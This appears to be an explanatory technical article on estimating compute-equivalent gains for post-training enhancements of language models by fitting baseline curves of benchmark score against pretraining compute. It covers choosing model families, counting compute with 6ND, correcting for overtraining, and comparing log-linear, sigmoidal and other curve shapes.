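# Estimating compute-equivalent gains by interpolating benchmark performance across model sizes

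## What a compute-equivalent gain is and why it needs a fitted curve

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in a model's initial training to match the improvement from a technique without using it. For example, if adding a few worked examples to the prompt raises a model's test score as much as using five times the computation in initial training would have, the technique has a CEG of 5 on that test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure and applied it to fourteen published techniques.

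Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a large body of text. Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this stage takes. OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took an estimated 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the score is the percentage of problems a model gets right. A model family is a group of models that share an architecture, data and training method but differ in size and training compute, such as Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

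A post-training enhancement is a technique applied after pretraining that cheaply improves a model's performance. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the prompt contains a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model then reasons in a similar way before it answers. Other enhancements give the model a calculator or a web browser, have it write a hundred candidate solutions and pick the best, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small, chosen set of data).

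Benchmark points are a poor unit for comparing such techniques. A ten-point gain on hard mathematics problems may reflect a very different improvement from a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Some benchmarks measure how well a model predicts text rather than how many answers it gets right. Training compute can serve as a common unit because more of it tends to raise performance on a wide range of tasks.

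The calculation that Davidson and colleagues propose has four steps. Measure the score $p$ of a model with pretraining compute $C$ and no enhancement. Measure the score $p^*$ of the model with the enhancement. Estimate the compute $C'$ at which a model without the enhancement would score $p^*$. Then report

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

They also require all training to be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer splits the compute between model size and data to minimize the loss (the model's error in predicting text). $C$ is then the least compute needed to reach the score $p$, and $C'$ the least needed to reach $p^*$.

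In their toy case, the enhanced model performs exactly as well as an unenhanced model with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5. To use invented numbers, if the base model took 10²² FLOP to train and scores 40%, the enhancement might lift it to 54%. If scores in this family rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, gaining those 14 points by scaling alone would take 10^(14/20) = 10^0.7, or about 5 times the compute. The matching compute $C'$ is therefore about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

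An enhancement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the pretraining compute, because extra pretraining helps broadly while many enhancements help only with particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, has a gain above 20 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge. It shows no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools is a translator. The ratio also leaves out the compute that the enhancement itself uses, which Davidson and colleagues track separately. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute, but some techniques multiply the compute needed to produce each answer by a hundred.

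### Why the matching compute is an estimate

Anyone with access to the model can measure $p$ and $p^*$, and $C$ describes a training run that took place, but $C'$ usually belongs to a model that nobody has trained. The PaLM family has three sizes, all trained on 780 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, so compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. It increases nearly eightfold from the smallest to the middle model and nearly ninefold from the middle to the largest. One can read $C'$ directly from the data only if the enhanced score equals one of the three plain scores, which almost never happens.

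Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, is a good example. On GSM8K the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scores slightly below the plain 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The gain from fine-tuning is therefore below 9, but anything from 1 to 9 would fit that observation, and the difference between a gain of 2 and a gain of 8 is hardly a detail. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the plain PaLM scores against the logarithm of compute, and the line put the gain at about 5. (Where an enhanced model beats a larger plain one, the ratio of their compute gives a lower bound instead, and many of their published figures are bounds of this kind.)

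One could in principle train models at the missing sizes, but each would require another pretraining run. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis from a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes that there is too little pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than the largest current ones. For very large gains, the matching compute is therefore purely hypothetical.

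So the usual procedure is to fit a baseline curve through the unenhanced models and read $C'$ from it. If $f$ is the curve that turns compute into a score, its inverse $f^{-1}$ turns a score into compute, and

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(p^*)}{C}.$$

The formula does not include the base model's own score $p$, which is used only as one of the points for fitting the curve. Davidson and colleagues use the formula when they have scores at three or more scales and a simple curve fits those scores well. They advise treating the results with caution, because benchmark scores often plateau or fall as models grow.

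Epoch AI used the same method for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning model", which OpenAI had trained further to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the likely base model, which gave a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 9. This avoids training a larger GPT-4o, but the estimate depends on how well the curve fits and on the guess about o1's base model.

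### A forerunner from reinforcement learning

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) had already used compute to measure performance in reinforcement learning. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* studied agents that learn to play games from rewards, where the usual score is the average reward per episode. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent earns 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. The score therefore climbs unevenly with compute.

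They solved this by replacing the score with the compute needed to reach it. An agent's *intrinsic performance* is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the family to the same score, averaged over repeated training runs. Davidson and colleagues point out that a CEG is a ratio of two such quantities.

This view also explains the condition about compute-optimal training. Suppose the base model in the example above was trained inefficiently, and a better split between model size and data would have reached 40% with 0.8 × 10²² FLOP and 54% with 4 × 10²². The ratio of intrinsic performances is still 5. But $C'/C$ is only 4, because $C$ is the 10²² FLOP actually spent, so the base model's inefficient training makes the enhancement look weaker than it is.

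Hilton and colleagues needed a fitted curve too. The direct method would be to train models of many sizes and take the best one at each compute budget, but they judged that training enough sizes, with enough repeats to average out the noise, might not be feasible. Instead, they jointly fitted a power law relating intrinsic performance to model size and amount of play, and a function that converts score into compute. This function serves as $f^{-1}$. They assumed no particular shape for it, only that it is monotonic, so that a higher score never corresponds to less compute.

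*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that intrinsic performance cannot, by definition, be used to predict how well an agent will perform with more compute, although it does help in deciding how to allocate a compute budget. A CEG has the same limitation because it is also measured in compute. A developer who knows that an enhancement is worth a factor of 5 still doesn't know whether that factor corresponds to 14 points on the benchmark or 2.

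### Extra compute and compute saved

Davidson and colleagues define the gain as *extra compute*, the factor by which an unenhanced model would have to be scaled up to match the enhanced one. They concede that *compute saved* would be an equally valid definition. It measures how much smaller the training run could have been if the developer had used the enhancement and settled for the base model's score. People often treat the two as the same. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures how much additional compute a model needs without an algorithmic improvement, but describes a gain of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute.

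That is harmless as long as the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the two definitions give different values. In the invented example, the base model scores 40%, the enhanced model scores 54%, and the baseline slope is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. The extra compute is therefore a factor of 5. The compute saved depends on how fast the scores of *enhanced* models change with compute, which the example has not yet specified.

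| Rise in enhanced score per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed to reach 54% without the enhancement | Compute saved in reaching 40% with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 times | 25 times |
| 20 points | 5 times | 5 times |
| 30 points | 5 times | 2.9 times |

In the bottom row, the enhanced score falls from 54% to 40% when compute shrinks by a factor of 2.9 (14/30 of a tenfold step on a log scale). Compute saved comes out lower here because it is measured on a smaller model, where the enhancement works less well. Chain-of-thought prompting tends to follow this pattern, since it usually helps larger models more. Extra compute is also more practical to estimate, because it takes a single enhanced score and one curve, whereas compute saved requires enhanced scores at several scales.

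In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity by defining the gain as a function of compute, $g$. For every $C$ in the function's domain, a model with the new method and compute $C/g(C)$ performs as well as a model with the old method and compute $C$. They use "CEG multiplier" for the value of $g$ at the compute of a particular model that uses the old method. They study pretraining algorithms such as architectures and optimizers, but the definition also applies to enhancements.

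For the bottom row of the table, $g$ is 2.9 at 10²² FLOP and 5 at 5 × 10²² FLOP. If both trends continued, it would be about 14 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute saved and extra compute are both values of $g$. Compute saved is $g(C)$, where $C$ is the base model's compute, and extra compute is $g(C')$, where $C'$ is the matching compute. A multiplier in the sense of Gundlach and colleagues, taken relative to the base model, is therefore the compute saved, and it equals the CEG of Davidson and colleagues only if $g$ is constant between $C$ and $C'$.

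The variation can be large. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, and LSTMs, an older design, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss (after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove). At a loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a loss of 2.5, which is better and takes more training to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Quoting either figure without its loss would mislead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research organisation, accordingly defines the gain at a given level of performance. It also reports that no existing work provides a clean function from compute to gain for performance on end tasks, as exists for pretraining loss. A published CEG for a post-training enhancement is therefore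 normally the gain at a single point, and nobody knows how that gain changes with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also note that if performance under one method levels off, the function may have no value at some scores, because informally the matching compute would be infinite. Davidson and colleagues encountered this with agent scaffolds, programs that let a language model run code, store memories or browse the web. Without a scaffold, a model of any size fails many tasks that require these abilities, and Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for those tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also consider a function known to be constant, for which any score that both methods reach gives the same answer. They argued that this was approximately true when they swapped single components of a small Transformer, so they compared the variants at the lowest loss that all of them attained.

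### The estimate in order

1. Choose a model family and the base model within it.
2. Work out the pretraining compute of each model.
3. Score every model on the benchmark without the enhancement.
4. Fit a baseline curve of score against compute.
5. Measure the enhanced score.
6. Find the matching compute, where the baseline curve reaches the enhanced score.
7. Divide it by the base model's pretraining compute, and put error bars on the result.

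## Choosing the models and working out their training compute

### What a usable family needs

The models on a baseline curve should differ as little as possible except in training compute, so Davidson and colleagues prefer to compare models from a single family. The developer must also have published the models' parameter and token counts, because their training compute can't be reliably estimated without them.

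Mixing model families supplies many more points, but a curve through them would partly measure differences in the quality of the families' training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined scores from a public leaderboard with about 2,000 new evaluations run through the leaderboard's own pipeline. Even with the scoring held fixed, base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less.

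The plain scores and the enhanced score also need the same prompt, number of worked examples and scoring code, except where the enhancement changes them. For chain-of-thought prompting, the plain prompt should contain the same example questions and answers without the reasoning.

GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, show how much this can matter. The 6.7-billion-parameter model with one worked example in its prompt outscored the 175-billion-parameter model with none, which Davidson and colleagues count as a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26. If a developer tests a fine-tuned model with a few examples in the prompt but copies the plain models' scores from a paper that used none, they may credit the fine-tuning with a large gain that came from the prompt. Rerunning every model, including the plain ones, avoids this, although some variation between evaluation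 set-ups will remain.

### Open families available in 2026

Few open families meet all of these conditions. Of those that do, Pythia (2023) still has the most sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses ten of them, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that the models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The smallest models are of limited use. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out all those below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.

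Delphi is a newer model suite from Marin, an open model-building project. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation page for one of the models, a single recipe sets the configuration for every compute budget from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and every run is scored with the same evaluation suite. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs, of which 81 used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three used 10²¹, three used 10²² and one used 10²³.

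Only the best Delphi model at each compute budget belongs on a baseline curve. At each of the smaller budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes to find the best one, so most of these models are deliberately far from optimal. The 6.7-billion-parameter model on that page, for example, was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Marin also reports that below roughly 10²¹ FLOP, accuracy stays near chance even as the probabilities behind the answers improve, so only three levels of compute are usable for a benchmark scored by accuracy.

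The table below takes its figures for Llama 3.x and Qwen3 from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that lists parameters, tokens and compute for both families. The other ranges mostly come from applying the 6ND formula, explained in the next subsection, to rounded parameter counts.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
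| Pythia | Ten sizes, 14M to 12B | 300B each | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ to 2.2 × 10²² | Small sizes perform poorly |
| Delphi, best model per budget | Up to 25B | Up to 628B | 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ (above chance) | One run at the top budget |
| OLMo 2, checkpoints at 1T tokens | 1B, 7B, 13B | 1T each | 6.0 × 10²¹, 4.2 × 10²², 7.8 × 10²² | Unfinished training runs |
| open-sci-ref | Four sizes, up to 1.7B | Three budgets, up to 1T | Up to 1.0 × 10²² | Small models only |
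| Qwen3 | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 36T each | 3.7 × 10²³, 8.6 × 10²³, 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Narrow range, heavily overtrained |
| Llama 3.x | 1B, 3B, 8B | 9T, 9T, 15T | 5.4 × 10²², 1.6 × 10²³, 7.2 × 10²³ | Unequal token counts |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T, 5.5T | 2.5 × 10²³, 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Two sizes only |

The size and token count of the largest Delphi model come from Marin's *About Delphi*. The OLMo 2 row uses an idea from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which samples checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. This gives equal token counts across sizes, but a mid-run checkpoint usually scores lower than a model whose developer planned to stop there, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

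*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) is attractive because it uses one architecture and one evaluation protocol across nine collections of training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents its runs in detail, but its two model sizes use different variants of the attention mechanism. Two larger collections are less suitable than their numbers suggest. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) released 255 models, all trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Judging by Delphi, models trained with so little compute would probably score at chance on most benchmarks. *Gemstones* offers over 4,000 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters, but deliberately varies their shapes and training settings.

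### Counting compute with 6ND

For most language models, a short formula gives the pretraining compute:

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. $D$ counts tokens processed, so a developer who goes through the same text twice must count it twice.

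*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, used this calculation. Its "2.7B" model has 2.65 billion parameters, and 6 × 2.65 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ comes to 4.77 × 10²¹ FLOP. Developers now use 6ND as an axis for comparing models, as in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so $N$ in the formula should be the number of parameters active per token. The formula leaves out the attention operation, which compares tokens with one another. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at less than 10% of total compute for the models it covers, though the share grows with the length of the text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version, calculated with a script that counts every major operation instead of with the formula.

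For very small models, the embedding table can cause a larger error. This table is used to look up a list of numbers for each token, which adds parameters but almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, calculates the original Transformer's training compute layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, 6ND would give 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40% more, mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in embedding tables.

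An error that inflates every model's compute by the same percentage cancels out of a CEG, but the embedding error doesn't, because embeddings make up a larger share of a small model's parameters. A model family that extends down to tens of millions of parameters therefore needs its compute counted layer by layer at every size.

All the models on a curve should also come from the same training stage. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, then trained on another 150 billion in two further stages. Those stages add only 2.5% to the compute but could change benchmark scores by much more.

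### When parameters can stand in for compute

If every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, $D$ cancels and the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters. For example, OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 sizes on 300 billion tokens. The 175-billion-parameter model has 13.5 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter model, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 13.6 times as much training compute for it.

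AlphaCode, DeepMind's code-writing model, is a case where the shortcut fails. The version labelled 300M has 284 million parameters and trained on 354 billion tokens. The version labelled 1B has 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 590 billion. The parameter ratio is 3.9, but the compute ratio is

$$\frac{1.1\times10^{9}\times590\times10^{9}}{284\times10^{6}\times354\times10^{9}}\approx 6.5,$$

which Davidson and colleagues give as about 6. The gap can be far wider. In the figures that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collects for Google's LaMDA family, the largest model has 16 times as many parameters as the 8.6-billion-parameter one, but took 82 times as much compute, because it also saw five times as many tokens.

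Sometimes equal token counts are only an assumption. In a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues compared Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters and used the ratio of their sizes as the ratio of training compute, although the paper that reported the scores did not state the token counts.

### Closed models

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so Davidson and colleagues used common estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They credit LATS, an agent scaffold, with a gain above 10 because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plain GPT-4 on a coding benchmark. The 10 is the ratio of the two compute estimates. Epoch AI bases its GPT-4 figure on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. It calls estimates of this kind speculative and gives them a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in each direction.

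GPT-4o, whose compute is the denominator in the earlier estimate for o1, is no better documented. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests GPT-4o's base model was "perhaps" smaller and overtrained, and is similarly tentative about GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Without $N$ and $D$, nobody outside the company that trained such a model can check whether it was close to compute-optimal.

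If a developer discloses the hardware but not the architecture, one can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved, called utilization. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on the equivalent of 2,500 days on one V100 chip at 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization. Utilization in large runs is typically between 30% and 50%, and at 50% the estimate would be two-thirds higher.

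When other information is scarce, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to other models. Even if these estimates are accurate, they are unusable here because putting them on a baseline curve would be circular, and Epoch warns against using them to study how benchmarks relate to compute. Its database records the estimation method, so one can filter them out.

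### Undertrained and overtrained models

The definition of a CEG requires compute-optimal training, but hardly any model family is trained that way. An undertrained model has seen too few tokens for its size, and an overtrained model has seen more than is optimal. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In either case, the same compute could have produced a lower loss and probably a higher score. The effect on the CEG depends on where the model is on the curve.

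PaLM-540B was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter, when about 20 would have been optimal. Its scores are therefore lower than the same compute could have achieved, which flattens the upper end of the curve. On a flatter curve, a given gain in score takes more compute, so the CEG comes out too high. Davidson and colleagues accept that this inflates their PaLM-based estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, and give it as one reason their second estimate, with newer models, was much lower.

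An overtrained *small* model has the opposite effect. It pulls down the lower end of the curve and makes the slope steeper, so scaling looks more effective than it is and the CEG comes out too low. Small models that are weak for other reasons do the same. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* placed outside models on a common compute axis and found that some steep scaling trends were artifacts of weak small models.

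Overtraining is the more likely problem with current open models. Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter and Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,000, so the smaller model is much further from the compute-optimal ratio.

### Converting to compute at equal loss

If a formula predicts loss from $N$ and $D$, one can replace each model's actual compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022 in the work that led to Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted it. The original optimization had stopped too early, and its coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refitted formula, which agrees with Chinchilla's 20, is

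$$L = 482.01\,N^{-0.3478} + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658} + 1.8172.$$

The constant is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss $R$, and they shrink as the model and its training data grow.

If two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters are both trained on 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.0316 for both. The size term is 0.1733 for the smaller model, giving $R$ = 0.2049, and 0.0815 for the larger one, giving $R$ = 0.1131.

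The next step is to find the cheapest way to reach each value of $R$. Since $C = 6ND$, raising $N$ by 1% costs as much as raising $D$ by 1%. At the optimum, both changes must therefore reduce the loss equally, which requires

$$0.3478\cdot\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} = 0.3658\cdot\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

The size term then makes up 51.3% of $R$ and the data term 48.7%. Solving for $N$ and $D$ shows that a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens would match the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model. Matching the larger model's loss would take about 186 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

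| Model | Tokens per parameter | Actual compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Least compute for that loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B on 15T tokens | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 | 1.31 × 10²³ |
| 70B on 15T tokens | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.930 | 3.66 × 10²⁴ |
| Ratio | | 8.75 | | 28.0 |

Both models are overtrained. The smaller one took 5.5 times as much compute as its loss required, and the larger one took 1.7 times as much. The ratio can also be calculated more directly, because compute along the optimal path is proportional to $R$ raised to the power −(1/0.3478 + 1/0.3658) = −5.61, and (0.2049/0.1131)^5.61 is again about 28.

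For example, suppose the 8-billion-parameter model scores 40%, the larger one scores 60%, and an enhancement lifts the smaller one to 50%. That is halfway between the two scores, so a straight line in log compute gives a CEG of √8.75, or 3.0, using actual compute, and √28, or 5.3, using converted compute. The smaller model's compute is the denominator of the CEG and needs converting too, because otherwise the result would divide optimal compute by actual compute.

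The same calculation shows both biases within PaLM. Between the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, it raises the compute ratio from 7.75 to about 9.6, because the smallest model was trained on 98 tokens per parameter. Between the models with 62 and 540 billion parameters, it lowers the ratio from 8.7 to about 5.1. On GSM8K, the 62-billion model with chain-of-thought prompting outperformed the 540-billion model without it. Davidson and colleagues report a gain of about 9 for this, which the calculation would reduce to about 5.

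The correction matters much less when every model size has the same number of tokens per parameter, even if that number isn't optimal, because each model then wastes a similar share of its compute. If the 70-billion-parameter model had also seen 1,875 tokens per parameter, the actual ratio would have been 77 and the converted ratio 71. Equal tokens per parameter are therefore a better sign that a model family is usable than equal total tokens.

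All of this assumes that the benchmark score depends only on the loss, which is doubtful across model families. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier works in which benchmark performance was only weakly coupled to pretraining loss, partly because data and architectures differed. The assumption is more plausible within one family, but a large model with little training and a small one with a lot could still have the same loss and score differently on, say, a test of factual recall.

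The conversion also assumes that a formula fitted to DeepMind's models holds for a family with different training data and a different architecture. *Gemstones* reports that model shape and training settings affect what scaling laws prescribe. A formula fitted to the family itself would be ideal, though even the developer's own estimate of the optimum may be slightly off. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that a widely used fitting method biases the estimated split between model size and training data, even on noise-free synthetic data.

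Extrapolation is probably the bigger worry. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had up to about 16 billion parameters and were trained on up to about 500 billion tokens, while the example uses 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Using the original coefficients instead of the refitted ones changes the ratio from 28 to 20. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other fits of the same type of formula that matched the data as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that difference may cancel in a ratio between two models, but probably not all of it.

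In a direct test on Delphi, *Meta Models* fitted a Chinchilla formula to the 81 smaller runs and predicted the seven larger ones. Its average error was 0.149 nats (the unit of loss), compared with 0.018 for Marin's own forecast. The predicted losses of the two models in the example differ by only 0.092 nats. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter pair, we can therefore be much more confident in the direction of the correction than in the figure of 28, so it makes sense to publish the CEG with and without the correction.

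## Choosing between log-linear, sigmoidal and other curves

Once every model has a compute figure and a plain score, the next step is to choose a shape for the baseline curve. The usual candidates tend to agree in the middle of the data, but their compute estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more near chance or the maximum score.

In the formulas below, the floor $g$ is the score of a model that has learned almost nothing, usually the chance level. The ceiling $u$ is the score the curve approaches as compute grows.

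### Six curves and their inverses

A log-linear fit is a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

$$p = a + b\log_{10}C, \qquad C' = 10^{(p^*-a)/b}.$$

The slope $b$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The line is unbounded, so it eventually predicts scores below 0% and above 100%.

A sigmoidal fit avoids this:

$$p = g + \frac{u-g}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}, \qquad C' = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{p^*-g}{u-p^*}\right)^{1/B}.$$

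$C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and $B$ sets the steepness. The fraction in the inverse is the score's distance above the floor divided by its distance below the ceiling, and it works like betting odds. Ten times the compute multiplies these odds by $10^B$. If the curve passes through the base model's score, the CEG is the ratio of the enhanced odds to the base odds, raised to the power $1/B$.

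Krajewski and colleagues' alternative is a power law in the negative logarithm of accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, first rescale the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

$$q = \frac{p-g}{1-g}, \qquad -\ln q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad C' = \left(\frac{A}{-\ln q^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

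Here $p$ and $g$ are fractions, not percentages. This curve is also S-shaped in log compute, but it is lopsided, steepest at $q = 1/e$ (about 37% of the way from chance to a perfect score) and slow to approach the top. For GSM8K, the published coefficients imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.37. The columns of the coefficient table are labeled A and alpha, but the numbers only give sensible scores if they are $e^{-\alpha}$ and $\ln A$. On the GSM8K curve, going from 30% to 50% takes $(1.204/0.693)^{1/0.373} \approx 4.4$ times the compute.

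Bhagia and colleagues took a two-step route in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). One curve converts compute into loss, and a second converts loss into score:

$$L = \lambda C^{-\beta} + L_\infty, \qquad p = g + \frac{u-g}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}.$$

To invert it, one works backwards, first finding the loss that corresponds to the enhanced score and then the compute that corresponds to that loss:

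$$L^* = L_0 + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{u-p^*}{p^*-g}, \qquad C' = \left(\frac{\lambda}{L^*-L_\infty}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The loss here is normally the model's loss on the benchmark questions, not on general text. The main reason to use this approach is that this loss often falls steadily while accuracy is still at chance.

The broken power law, from Caballero and colleagues' *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), joins power laws with smooth bends. With one bend it is

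$$p = a + bC^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

It has no general inverse formula. One finds $C'$ numerically, for example by repeatedly halving the interval in which the curve crosses $p^*$.

Finally, one can skip the fitting and draw straight lines between neighbouring points. If the enhanced score lies between the scores of models $i$ and $i+1$, then

$$\log_{10}C' = \log_{10}C_i + \frac{p^*-p_i}{p_{i+1}-p_i}\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{i+1}}{C_i}.$$

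| Curve | Free parameters | Fewest model sizes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2 | 2 | Tenfold compute adds the same number of points at every score |
| Sigmoidal | 4, or 2 if floor and ceiling are fixed | 4, or 2 | The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint |
| Power law in −log accuracy | 2 | 2 | The floor is known and the ceiling is 100% |
| Two-step | 7 | 4 | Compute affects the score only through the loss |
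| Broken power law, one bend | 6 | 6 | Two power laws meet in a smooth bend |
| Lines between neighbours | 0 | 2, one on each side of the enhanced score | Scores rise with size and contain little noise |

The two-step approach needs only four model sizes because each model provides both a loss and a score. A curve fitted to the minimum number of sizes normally passes through every point exactly, so checking the fit requires at least one more size.

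### Why no single shape suits every benchmark

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, model it that way. Each question $j$ has its own sigmoid $\sigma$, with a difficulty $z_j$ and a steepness $d_j$, and the model's ability rises in a straight line with log compute:

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\big(d_j(a\log C + b - z_j)\big).$$

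If the questions' difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range, each tenfold increase in compute lets the model answer roughly the same number of new questions, and the average score rises in a nearly straight line against log compute. If most questions are about equally hard, the average score follows a steep S-curve. If a benchmark has one group of easy questions and one of hard questions, the curve can plateau between the two groups. The best curve therefore depends on the mix of questions, which is why Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula by trying it on many benchmarks instead of deriving it.

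One could use the question-level formula as a baseline curve. Truong and colleagues tested it on 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Once the difficulty and steepness of every question are known, only $a$ and $b$ remain to fit, and 50 questions per benchmark are enough to place a new model. But the method first requires other models' results on each question, and their preferred version predicts the probability a model gives to the correct choice rather than the model's accuracy.

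### Why a straight line misleads near chance and near the ceiling

Suppose the true baseline curve is a sigmoid on a four-option multiple-choice test, with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and $B = 0.5$. Differentiating the formula gives the slope at any score:

$$\frac{dp}{d\log_{10}C} = B\ln 10\;\frac{(p-g)(u-p)}{u-g}.$$

The slope peaks at 21.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, at a score of 62.5%, and falls to zero at both ends. A ten-point improvement is therefore equivalent to very different amounts of compute depending on the starting score.

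| Base score to enhanced score | True CEG | CEG from a line with the midpoint slope |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 37% | 48 | 2.9 |
| 55% to 65% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 85% to 95% | 12 | 2.9 |

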